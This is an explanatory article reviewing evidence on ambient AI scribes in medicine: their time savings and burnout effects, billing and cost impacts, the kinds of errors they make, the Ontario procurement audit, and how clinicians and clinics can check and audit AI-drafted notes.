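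An LLM then selects what belongs in the note and puts it in order. If the woman mentions her ulcer only as she puts on her coat, the model should still list it under her past illnesses. It should leave out the talk about her grandson but keep the fact that she can no longer carry him upstairs. The model can misjudge what matters.

At Stanford, the draft appears in the EHR within minutes under four headings: history of the present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. A separate section states that the doctor told the patient about the recording and reviewed the draft. The doctor corrects the text, adds what is missing and signs.

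Notes drafted by AI can need substantial editing. One clinician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* valued the tool for taking notes but complained that it "simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing".

The recording also misses anything that isn't said aloud. If the doctor bends the woman's knee and notices fluid around the joint but doesn't mention it, the scribe can't record it. The doctor has to say "There's some fluid here, and it bends to about 100 degrees", or type it in later. The same applies to a limp, a nod, an X-ray viewed without comment, and the doctor's unspoken reasons for ruling out gout. Speaking aloud lets the patient hear what the doctor has found, but a doctor may not want to think aloud about a possible cancer.

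### Three randomised trials

The trial of 238 physicians mentioned earlier took place at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned doctors from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe, for two months from November 2024. Compared with the control group, Nabla users cut their time on notes by 9.5%. DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

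This is only weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. Given the size of the trial, Nabla's true effect could be anywhere from a 2% to a 17% saving, and DAX's could be anywhere from a 9% saving to a 6% increase. Those ranges overlap a good deal, and doctors said the two products performed similarly.

Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, so the 9.5% saving is an average that includes many notes the doctors wrote themselves. If all of the saving came from recorded visits, and those notes would normally have taken as long as any others, Nabla cut the time spent writing them by about a third.

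Researchers at the University of Wisconsin randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a scribe called Abridge in three waves of 22. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the researchers chose this "stepped-wedge" design because giving the tool to everyone at once was impractical. According to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that includes the trial, a score for exhaustion and disengagement from work fell by 0.44 points over the 24 weeks, and documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day.

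UW Health's own announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, reports a saving of 30 minutes a day and includes the claim that such a trial provides "indisputable data". That claim is too strong for a trial of 66 people who knew when they had the scribe and rated their own exhaustion.

The third trial, at Duke University, compared two scribes with each other. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomly divided 160 volunteer clinicians into two groups, which used the products in opposite orders. Clinicians spent about three minutes less per day in notes with product B than with product A, and they were more satisfied with product B. Burnout scores fell by similar amounts with both. There was no meaningful difference in "pajama time", the time clinicians spend working on records outside their scheduled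 hours.

The Duke trial is good evidence about which of its two products saves more time, but weaker evidence that either is better than no scribe, because that comparison relies on how the same clinicians felt and worked before using one.

### What the "16 minutes" measures

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. It measured how each group's working time changed and subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that changed for everybody, such as an EHR update. It can't fully remove differences between clinicians who sign up for a scribe and those who don't, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose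 for themselves whether to get one.

Scribe users spent 16.0 fewer minutes (10%) on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes (3%) in the EHR overall. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

The study reports the 16-minute saving per eight hours of scheduled patient time, but summaries of it use other units. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* gives the saving per encounter. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from one of the health systems that led the research, describes it as a daily saving.

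With 20-minute appointments, the scribe saves about 40 seconds per patient. It could not save 16 minutes per patient, because these clinicians spent about 161 minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours before they got it. Eight hours is 24 appointments, so saving 16 minutes on each would free 384 minutes, more than twice the time they spent on documentation.

The time saving is "daily" only for a doctor who sees patients for a full eight hours a day. Many academic doctors spend much of the week on research or teaching, and one with 16 scheduled patient hours a week would save about 32 minutes a week.

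Users might notice an even smaller benefit. Before statistical adjustment, documentation time fell by about 7 minutes among scribe users and rose by about 7 minutes among their colleagues, so roughly half of the measured benefit was an increase that the scribe users avoided.

Some groups saved more time. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, which Rotenstein described to TechTarget as "actually a big deal". Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits also saved 27 minutes, compared with 10 for the rest. Trainee doctors saved 94 minutes, but only 37 of them had a scribe, so the figure could be very different in a larger group.

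### Eye contact, emergencies and hospital wards

Most of these figures come from EHR software, which records when a clinician is active in a note. In Singapore, Tan and Heng instead had five trained observers time nine clinicians over 169 consultations, some with the scribe Note Buddy and some without. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per consultation with the scribe, 15% less than the 5.3 minutes it took without. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe, compared with 70% without.

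The visits did not get significantly shorter. Consultations averaged 10.9 minutes with the scribe and 11.5 without, and the total time per patient, including preparation and writing afterwards, was 13.2 minutes with it and 13.7 without. The sample of nine clinicians was small, and they may have looked up more because someone was watching them. But this is the most direct evidence that a scribe changes what happens during the consultation. Of the 39 patients who answered a survey, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

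In an emergency department, doctors move quickly between patients and often write notes in fragments. Preiksaitis and colleagues analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026. When doctors used an AI scribe, they spent 73 seconds less on documentation during the shift and 9 seconds more after it.

The doctors decided when to use the scribe, and they tended to use it for video visits and for younger, less seriously ill patients. The researchers adjusted for this. They also checked whether unrelated computer work, such as ordering tests, took less time in the same visits, as one would expect if these patients were simply easier. It mostly did not, which makes it more likely that the scribe itself saved the time.

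Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a doctor could save 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift by using the scribe for all 20 patients. In practice, doctors used it in 18% of visits, which would save a little over four minutes per shift.

A human scribe may save doctors more time than an AI one. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. A hospital that replaces its human scribes with software could therefore give its doctors more work, though it may save on wages.

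Research on hospital use is more recent. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026) covered several hospital sites and professions and found that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. It is weaker evidence than the trials because it is a before-and-after study.

Scribes can make notes shorter or longer. At Stanford, notes were about 690 characters (roughly 6%) shorter when doctors used the scribe. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study with the opposite result. The difference may depend on what the scribe replaces. A doctor who used to paste in long blocks of standard text may get a shorter note, while one who used to type three lines will probably get a longer one.

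Longer notes could cancel some of the benefit. If a scribe saves the note's author 40 seconds but five colleagues each need ten seconds more to find the diagnosis, the clinic loses time overall.

### Why the savings vary so much

The results look more consistent as savings per visit. The table includes a study of 3,442 physicians, taken from the review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*. The figure for Rotenstein and colleagues is based on an assumed appointment length of 20 minutes.

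| Study | Saving per visit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | 73 seconds | Emergency visits without the scribe |
| Tan and Heng | 48 seconds | The same clinicians' visits without the scribe |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | About 40 seconds | Colleagues without a scribe, over the same period |
| Study of 3,442 physicians | About 12 seconds | Physicians who did not use the scribe, in the same setting |

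The last row shows why a comparison group matters. Scribe users' time in notes fell by 30 seconds per visit, from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, but non-users' time also fell by 18 seconds, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The scribe's apparent effect is the difference, about 12 seconds. Without the non-users, the researchers would have credited it with the full 30.

How often clinicians use the tool explains much of the remaining variation. The two highest figures count only visits with a scribe, whereas Rotenstein and colleagues averaged over everyone who had access, including people who rarely turned it on. Only 32% of those clinicians were known to use it in at least half of their visits. A buyer should therefore ask in what share of visits existing customers use the product. But making reluctant doctors use a scribe more might not produce the savings that frequent users get, since some frequent users presumably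 choose it because it suits the way they work.

The results also depend on how time is measured. At Stanford, the software stopped counting after five seconds without activity, so it could miss time a doctor spent thinking about a sentence. It also couldn't distinguish typing after a visit from typing while the patient talks. If a scribe reduces only the typing done while the patient talks, measured documentation time falls and the doctor can look up, but the doctor doesn't go home any earlier, which may be what happened in Singapore.

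Some health systems report how quickly doctors close their charts, that is, finish and sign the record of a visit. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) also reports that after-hours work at this American health system fell by up to 16.6%. Both figures are best results, so a typical user should expect less. Doctors can also close charts much sooner without saving much work, because a chart spends most of the time before closure waiting. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the median time to close a visit fell by 7.1 hours among scribe users, but their median time in notes fell by only half a minute. After-hours documentation did not differ between users and non-users.

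Results from volunteers trying a new tool can overstate or understate its benefits. Volunteers may put more effort into making the tool work, but they may also be efficient already and have little time to save. The UCLA trial lasted only two months, and the best estimates from Rotenstein and colleagues cover the first five months. Doctors could become faster as they learn to use a scribe, or stop using it once the novelty wears off.

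Time savings are much larger in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians in simulated visits spent 69% less time on documentation with a scribe. They used the scribe in every visit assigned to it, and visits with actors don't have the interruptions of a real clinic. Even so, the visits were not significantly shorter. Vendors who promise to cut paperwork by two-thirds may be relying on a study like this one.

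### Why burnout improves more than time does

The UCLA trial provides the best clue to whether doctors feel less exhausted because they save time. Compared with the control group, DAX users saved no significant time, yet their exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Nabla users did save time, but their exhaustion fell by only 0.23 points, which just missed statistical significance. If the saved time were the reason, Nabla should have helped more.

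A likely explanation is that scribes make the work less tiring. A doctor who doesn't have to remember the whole conversation until evening, or listen and type at once, may finish the day less drained even if it is just as long. In the same trial, scores for the effort and pressure of the work fell by about 40 points out of 400 with DAX and 32 with Nabla, though the Nabla result was again not quite significant. Rebecca Mishuris, the *JAMA* study's senior author, also thinks the small time savings are unlikely to fully account for the changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham.

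Expectations could also explain part of the difference in burnout. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, many had hoped for one, and they reported their own burnout. Randomisation doesn't remove this problem, because those who got no scribe may have been disappointed.

The fall from 52% to 39% described earlier is weaker evidence because it comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after survey of volunteers.

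The relief is probably real, because the two randomised trials that had a comparison group without a scribe both found some improvement, but its size and duration are uncertain. Researchers could test it by following clinicians for a year or more and counting how many cut their hours or resign. These outcomes depend less than survey answers do on how someone feels about a new tool that day.

For now, a practice whose doctors are exhausted has a reasonable argument for trying a scribe, but one that hopes to send everyone home an hour earlier will probably be disappointed. A clinician in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

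### Where the saved time goes

In the *JAMA* study, scribe users saved 16.0 minutes on documentation but only 13.4 minutes of total EHR time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the EHR, such as checking notes, answering patients' messages and following up test results. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers did not track how clinicians used the time.

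Clinicians with a scribe also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. None of the five health systems required extra visits in return for a scribe, but others might, since these are the easiest way to pay for the software. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes an editorial by researchers at the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, who warn that health systems which rely on extra visits "risk squandering the benefits of time savings". The researchers want future studies to measure whether patients end up healthier.

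If a clinic wants doctors to spend the time a scribe saves on explaining treatments or answering messages, it should say so before the managers who paid for the scribe fill that time with more appointments.

### Billing codes and the cost of care

In the United States, doctors bill most visits at one of several levels. A higher level pays more, and the note has to justify it. Suppose the woman's doctor discusses her knee, blood pressure and diabetes, but hurriedly writes only about the knee. The note might then justify a lower payment than the work deserved. If an AI scribe recorded all three problems, the note could justify a higher level, and the insurer would pay more for the same conversation.

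Rotenstein and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at $167 per month for each clinician with a scribe, using the rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The increase could come from more visits, higher billing levels or both.

An earlier study by the University of California, San Francisco analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. The adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare uses to set payments. They also saw 2.8% more patients per week and brought in an estimated $3,044 more per year, according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

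Only about half of the increase in billing came from an increase in patients. The other half came from billing more per visit, by nearly 3% on average. Insurers did not reject more claims, but the researchers could not tell whether doctors were providing more services or just recording them more fully.

Some health systems report much larger gains. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US research organisation, in which one system took in an extra $1,004 per provider each month. An average across five systems is a safer guide for a buyer than one system's result. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the price of commercial scribes as $99 and up. If that is a monthly fee per clinician, $167 would cover the cheapest products but not one that costs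 $200, and the clinic would still need to pay for training and technical support.

When scribes increase a clinic's income, someone else pays for it. Trang (2026) reports that at a meeting held by the Peterson institute, investors, insurers and healthcare providers privately agreed that scribes lead to higher billing levels. In June, Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reported a forecast by the consultancy PwC that medical costs in employers' health plans would rise by 9% the following year. PwC named scribes and similar software as one of the largest causes.

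Insurers have an interest in blaming providers, and some of their figures cover more than scribes. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports an estimate from the insurer group Blue Cross Blue Shield that AI-assisted coding raised costs by $942 million through 2025. That figure includes software that chooses billing codes for hospitals, so it does not measure the cost of scribes alone. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), companies that make billing tools blame the billing system.

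Both sides may be partly right. Doctors may have been undercharging for years because their notes were incomplete, in which case scribes correct an old error. The Wisconsin trial provides some evidence for this, because the notes there gave better support for the diagnosis codes on the bill. But a scribe could also record a passing remark about blood pressure as a "problem addressed" when the doctor did nothing about it. Researchers would have to compare recordings, notes and bills from the same visits to find out how often each happens.

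DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many mid- and high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. If other insurers follow, the extra revenue may shrink, and a clinic that counted on it to pay for the software could still owe the fee without the revenue to cover it. Small practices are most at risk because they have fewer staff to contest the cuts.

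American patients may pay part of the difference if their insurance doesn't cover the whole bill. Where doctors receive a salary or a fixed sum per patient, a fuller note has much less effect on what anyone pays. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, considers the overall effect on health spending uncertain. Researchers at the University of Minnesota are running what they call the first nationwide study of the question and expect to finish it in December 2026.

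## Checking the note before it is signed

When a doctor signs a scribe's draft, any mistake left in it becomes part of the patient's record. In one American pilot, doctors found problems in about a third of the drafts they checked, and problems that could have caused serious harm in about one in 20.

### Six kinds of error

The examples in the table come from three studies. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors check their own drafts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran staged consultations through three commercial scribes. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* collects clinicians' reasons for correcting drafts.

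| Error | What happened | What the draft contained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient talked about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine | None of it | Taylor and colleagues |
| Hallucination | A doctor on the telephone said that they could not examine the patient | A physical examination, with a description of the rash | Fox and colleagues |
| Accidental inclusion | A nurse came in on business about another patient and discussed a chemotherapy order | The chemotherapy discussion | *Clinicians’ rationale* |
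| Wrong drug or dose | The doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose | Fox and colleagues |
| Retracted plan recorded as done | The doctor suggested a thumb splint, then at once chose a wrist brace instead | "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a splint) | Fox and colleagues |
| Wrong speaker | The patient's spouse had a transplant history | The transplant, as part of the patient's history | *Clinicians’ rationale* |

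Some wrong drug names are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Plausible mistakes are more dangerous because a hurried doctor could easily miss them. For example, one of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

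Two of the three products got the retracted splint wrong, but it came up in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common that error is. Similar mistakes were more frequent. One draft recorded a heart tracing (ECG) as done when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

Taylor and colleagues studied a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 doctors who volunteered used it for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them, usually on the same day. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The last column of the table counts ratings of 4 and 5.

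| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts in which it could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias (wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment) | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Hallucinations were less common than omissions, but about twice as likely to be serious. One serious error was a false diagnosis of diabetes, and another was an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a serious error, while 68% had no errors.

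At these rates, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day would get about two drafts with a hallucination (20 × 11.5% = 2.3) and three or four with an omission (20 × 18% = 3.6). About one draft a day would contain an error that could cause serious harm.

These figures are only a rough guide to a current product. The scribe dates from 2024, and most doctors checked fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. The doctors probably also missed some omissions, because they were checking notes of their own visits and couldn't notice that a patient's remark was missing if they had forgotten it themselves.

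### Comparisons with notes written by people

Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes, so a scribe's error rate means little without a comparison. Two studies published in April 2026 compared scribes with clinicians and got different results. Both used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), in which raters give a note 1 to 5 points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and brevity. Total scores range from 10 to 50.

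The first study comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap was especially large for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3.

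*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI scribes in Australia, using four consultations between GPs and actors. The GPs typed their own notes as usual. Three other GPs watched videos of the consultations and scored all the notes. The scribes averaged between 40 and 45 points and the GPs averaged 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

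The two studies may disagree largely because their clinicians had different tasks. Those in the American study only had to listen to a recording and write. The Australian GPs had to question, examine and advise a patient while they typed, which is closer to what a scribe would replace. However, four consultations are very few, and the raters' scores varied widely, with one giving the GPs' notes an average of 27 points and another 46.

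The GPs also lost points for "hallucinations" that were probably correct. For example, one said "let's get some blood tests done" and wrote down a liver function test. The GP knew which test they meant, whereas the same entry from a scribe would have been a guess. A scale that treats the two entries alike is a poor measure of how far a reader can trust the note.

### Why published error rates differ so much

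The study by Fox and colleagues shows how much an error rate depends on who or what counts the errors. They did the work at Composo and build commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit when buyers worry about errors. But they tested none of their own products and have published their method and every error they counted.

The researchers used 142 consultations, none with a real patient: 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Three scribes produced 565 notes from them in June and August 2026. An AI model flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes as important enough to review. The researchers then told two other AI models to reject each finding if they could reasonably defend the note, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained, many of them duplicate reports of the same error,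 affected 177 notes (31%).

The researchers then had the model review 115 of the notes, changing only the instructions. The model found errors in 28% of the notes when told not to count anything defensible as an error, and in 97% when asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want something corrected, however minor.

Neither figure is the true rate. Two clinicians checked samples of the errors the strict method kept and agreed with 32 out of 33, which suggests that the method raised few false alarms. But they also thought that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real, so the strict count is probably too low. People asked to check a suspected error may be inclined to agree that it is one.

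Some of these errors would be rarer in a clinic whose scribe is connected to the EHR. The products had no access to patient records and often invented names, sexes and dates. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding these invented details, the share of notes affected falls from 31% to 25%.

Studies also count different things. *Beyond human ears* mentions hallucination rates of 1% to 3%, while *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error of any kind. Both findings can be right. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes contained a hallucination. If hallucinations occur at random, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance of containing at least one, so a supplier could describe the same product as 98.5% accurate or as wrong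 in a quarter of notes.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In another study they cite, 35% of notes contained a hallucination when researchers counted anything in the note that nobody had said. The figure fell to 9% when the researchers accepted reasonable clinical inferences.

When studies use the same unit, their results can be much closer. Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of notes and Fox and colleagues found them in 15%, although one study relied on doctors and the other on AI models. A buyer who hears an error rate should ask what the supplier counted, who judged it and how strictly. It also helps to know how doctors' own notes did on the same test. In one supplier's study, 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes for the same visits contained a hallucination.

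### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how a buyer can find serious errors in products and still approve them. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 scribe vendors for doctors and clinics, though doctors and clinics could still buy from others.

As part of its selection of AI scribes, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a patient and a health professional. Medical professionals then compared the scribes' notes with the conversations. All 20 approved products made mistakes.

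| Mistake | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Made something up | 9 |

The invented content included blood tests and a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A doctor reading such a note later could conclude that someone had already checked for a lump.

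These results had little influence on which vendors won approval, because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum accuracy score, so a vendor that scored zero could still get the 371 points needed to pass from the other 510.

The test results may also overstate how well the products perform. Vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent in the notes with a declaration that they had not edited them. Nobody watched them do this, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note.

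OntarioMD, which helped to design the selection process, told doctors to review their drafts, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future and to explore making this confirmation compulsory, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy more weight. The audit also criticised the checks on privacy and security.

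In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Toronto consultant Will Falk replies that the test covered products from 2024, which newer and better ones have since replaced, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review".

The first objection is fair, since two recordings from 2024 can't show how often today's scribes make mistakes. However, Fox and colleagues found wrong drugs and invented examinations in notes from the summer of 2026, so these kinds of error have not disappeared. The second objection is weaker because Ontario assumed that doctors would review their notes but did not require any confirmation that they had. Neither objection answers the criticism of the scoring, because a buyer who gives accuracy 4% of the marks could choose a poor product in any year.

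When her own doctor used a scribe, the auditor general, Shelley Spence, asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards.

### Accents, noise and interpreters

If a scribe gets the words of a conversation wrong, its note will probably be wrong too. The Veterans Health Administration study included one recording with background noise and another in which someone wore a medical mask, and the scribes did even worse compared with the clinicians in those cases. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians’ rationale* also blamed accents and unclear sound for some of their scribes' mistakes.

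NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that scribes may also do worse with regional dialects and speech impairments, and that microphone position can affect the result. Ontario's vendors had to describe how they guarded against this kind of bias, but did not have to supply test results. A clinic should therefore try a scribe in its own rooms, with staff and volunteers who speak the way its patients do.

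Interpreters add another source of error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in English and Spanish that included 20 interpreter mistakes. Medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes. Eleven of the 20 mistakes reached the first scribe's notes, and 12 reached the second's. Of the 10 mistakes in relaying the patient's words, 8 reached the first scribe's notes and all 10 reached the second's. The scribes picked up only 3 and 2, respectively, of the 10 mistakes in relaying the doctor's words.

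One scene makes the second result less reassuring. The doctor said to take a painkiller every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, which the researchers counted as correct. But a real patient would have gone home with the wrong instructions, and the note would not have shown the mistake.

In another scene, the doctor asked about black stools, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools. That mistake could be dangerous for the woman with the painful knee, who once had a bleeding ulcer.

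A doctor who doesn't speak Spanish would find nothing wrong with either note. It is safer to ask the patient, through the interpreter, to repeat the instructions before leaving. If the scribe translated the visit itself, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests that someone who understands the language may need to check the translation.

### How carefully clinicians check

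Checking a draft removes errors. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors with a full waiting room may check drafts less thoroughly.

Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes from their pilot. Doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unedited. Some doctors changed an average of 2% of the words and others 69%. These figures don't directly measure how carefully doctors checked the notes, because a good draft needs few changes and some doctors rewrite for style. But if the unedited notes contained errors as often as the rest, about one note in 20 went into the record unedited and with an error. The true figure is probably lower, since doctors had more reason to leave a correct note alone.

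When clinicians edit AI drafts, they mostly change facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of the edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses. In one example, the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra changed from "one pump" to "500 mg". Only 4% involved how certain the note sounded, as when "due to" became "likely due to". The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study doesn't show how often clinicians sign without reading.

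Thorough checking also takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or 90 minutes for 20 notes. Tan and Heng timed clinicians in Singapore, who spent about 4.5 minutes per patient on all their documentation, so many doctors probably check drafts faster in practice than clinicians do in simulations. Some of the time scribes save may come from doctors skipping checks.

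Nobody seems to have measured how many errors remain in a note after a doctor signs it. Taylor Anderson, a researcher who has tested scribes at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that there was no research on the edited note that goes into the record. Guo and colleagues have since studied the edits, but did not count the errors that clinicians missed. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many of those errors doctors catch when working at their normal speed. Doctors would probably miss some, given how often automation bias affects them in other tasks.

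Software can do part of the checking, but it is worst at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues summarise their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested LLMs as reviewers of notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the LLMs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with omissions. The most sensitive method the researchers developed caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones. A clinic that uses an automatic checker therefore still needs doctors to look for what is missing.

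### How to check a note

The steps below concentrate on the places where Fox and colleagues found most of the important errors. The first is meant to catch omissions.

1. Before opening the draft, recall why the patient came, what you think is wrong and what the two of you agreed. Then make sure that all of it is there. Do this before the next patient if you can, and otherwise on the same day.
2. Compare every medicine, dose and allergy with the prescription and the patient's record. One scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. An emergency doctor who believed it might have withheld aspirin during a heart attack.
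3. Delete any examination finding that you did not make, especially after a telephone call, and add the ones you didn't say aloud.
4. Check that the diagnosis sounds as certain as you are.
5. Check whether the plan distinguishes what you have done, what you have ordered and what you only discussed.
6. Look at who each fact is about, particularly if a relative was in the room, and at any exact date.
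7. For each symptom or illness that the note rules out, ask yourself whether you asked about it.
8. If you can't remember, look at the transcript or ask the patient. If neither settles it, take the statement out or mark it as uncertain.

Suppose the doctor tells the woman with the painful knee, "We could inject it today. Actually, no, let's see what the surgeon thinks first." If the draft says "injection given" and the doctor misses it, the surgeon will think she has already had an injection that didn't help. The fifth step should catch this error.

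### How many notes an audit needs

A clinic also needs to know how its scribe performs over many visits. NHS England tells organisations to ask suppliers for error and omission rates, audit their own notes continually, and collect and analyse the results independently of the manufacturer.

Small audits can miss rare errors. If a scribe records the wrong drug in 1 note in 100, each note has a 0.99 chance of being free of that error, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes are all free of it is 0.99ⁿ.

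| Notes checked | Chance of seeing the error at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An auditor therefore needs to check about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of finding such an error, assuming they recognise it every time. An auditor who catches only half of these errors would need about 600. A test with two recordings, like Ontario's, will almost always miss an error this rare, which makes the number of products that recorded the wrong drug more worrying.

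More common problems show up sooner. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the California pilot, checking 55 drafts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Many more are needed to measure the rate precisely or to show that one product is better than another.

Checking 300 notes need not be a great burden. The doctors in the pilot took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the assessment form, so 300 forms would take about three hours, or 19 minutes each for ten doctors. Reading the notes takes longer, and comparing them with a transcript takes longer still, but the comparison is worth making for at least some notes because it can reveal missing details that the doctor has forgotten.

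The clinic should choose notes at random, then add extra notes from telephone calls, visits with interpreters and patients whose speech the scribe may transcribe poorly, counting these separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. It should use the same definitions each time and repeat the audit after a major software update. Taylor and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of notes that doctors leave unedited. If that share rises while the error rate in the drafts stays the same, doctors are probably checking them less carefully.

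### Who is responsible for a mistake

In England, the clinician who uses the scribe is accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record, and NHS England tells users to check every note. An employer that gives staff no time to check therefore can't expect "the software wrote it" to be a strong defence.

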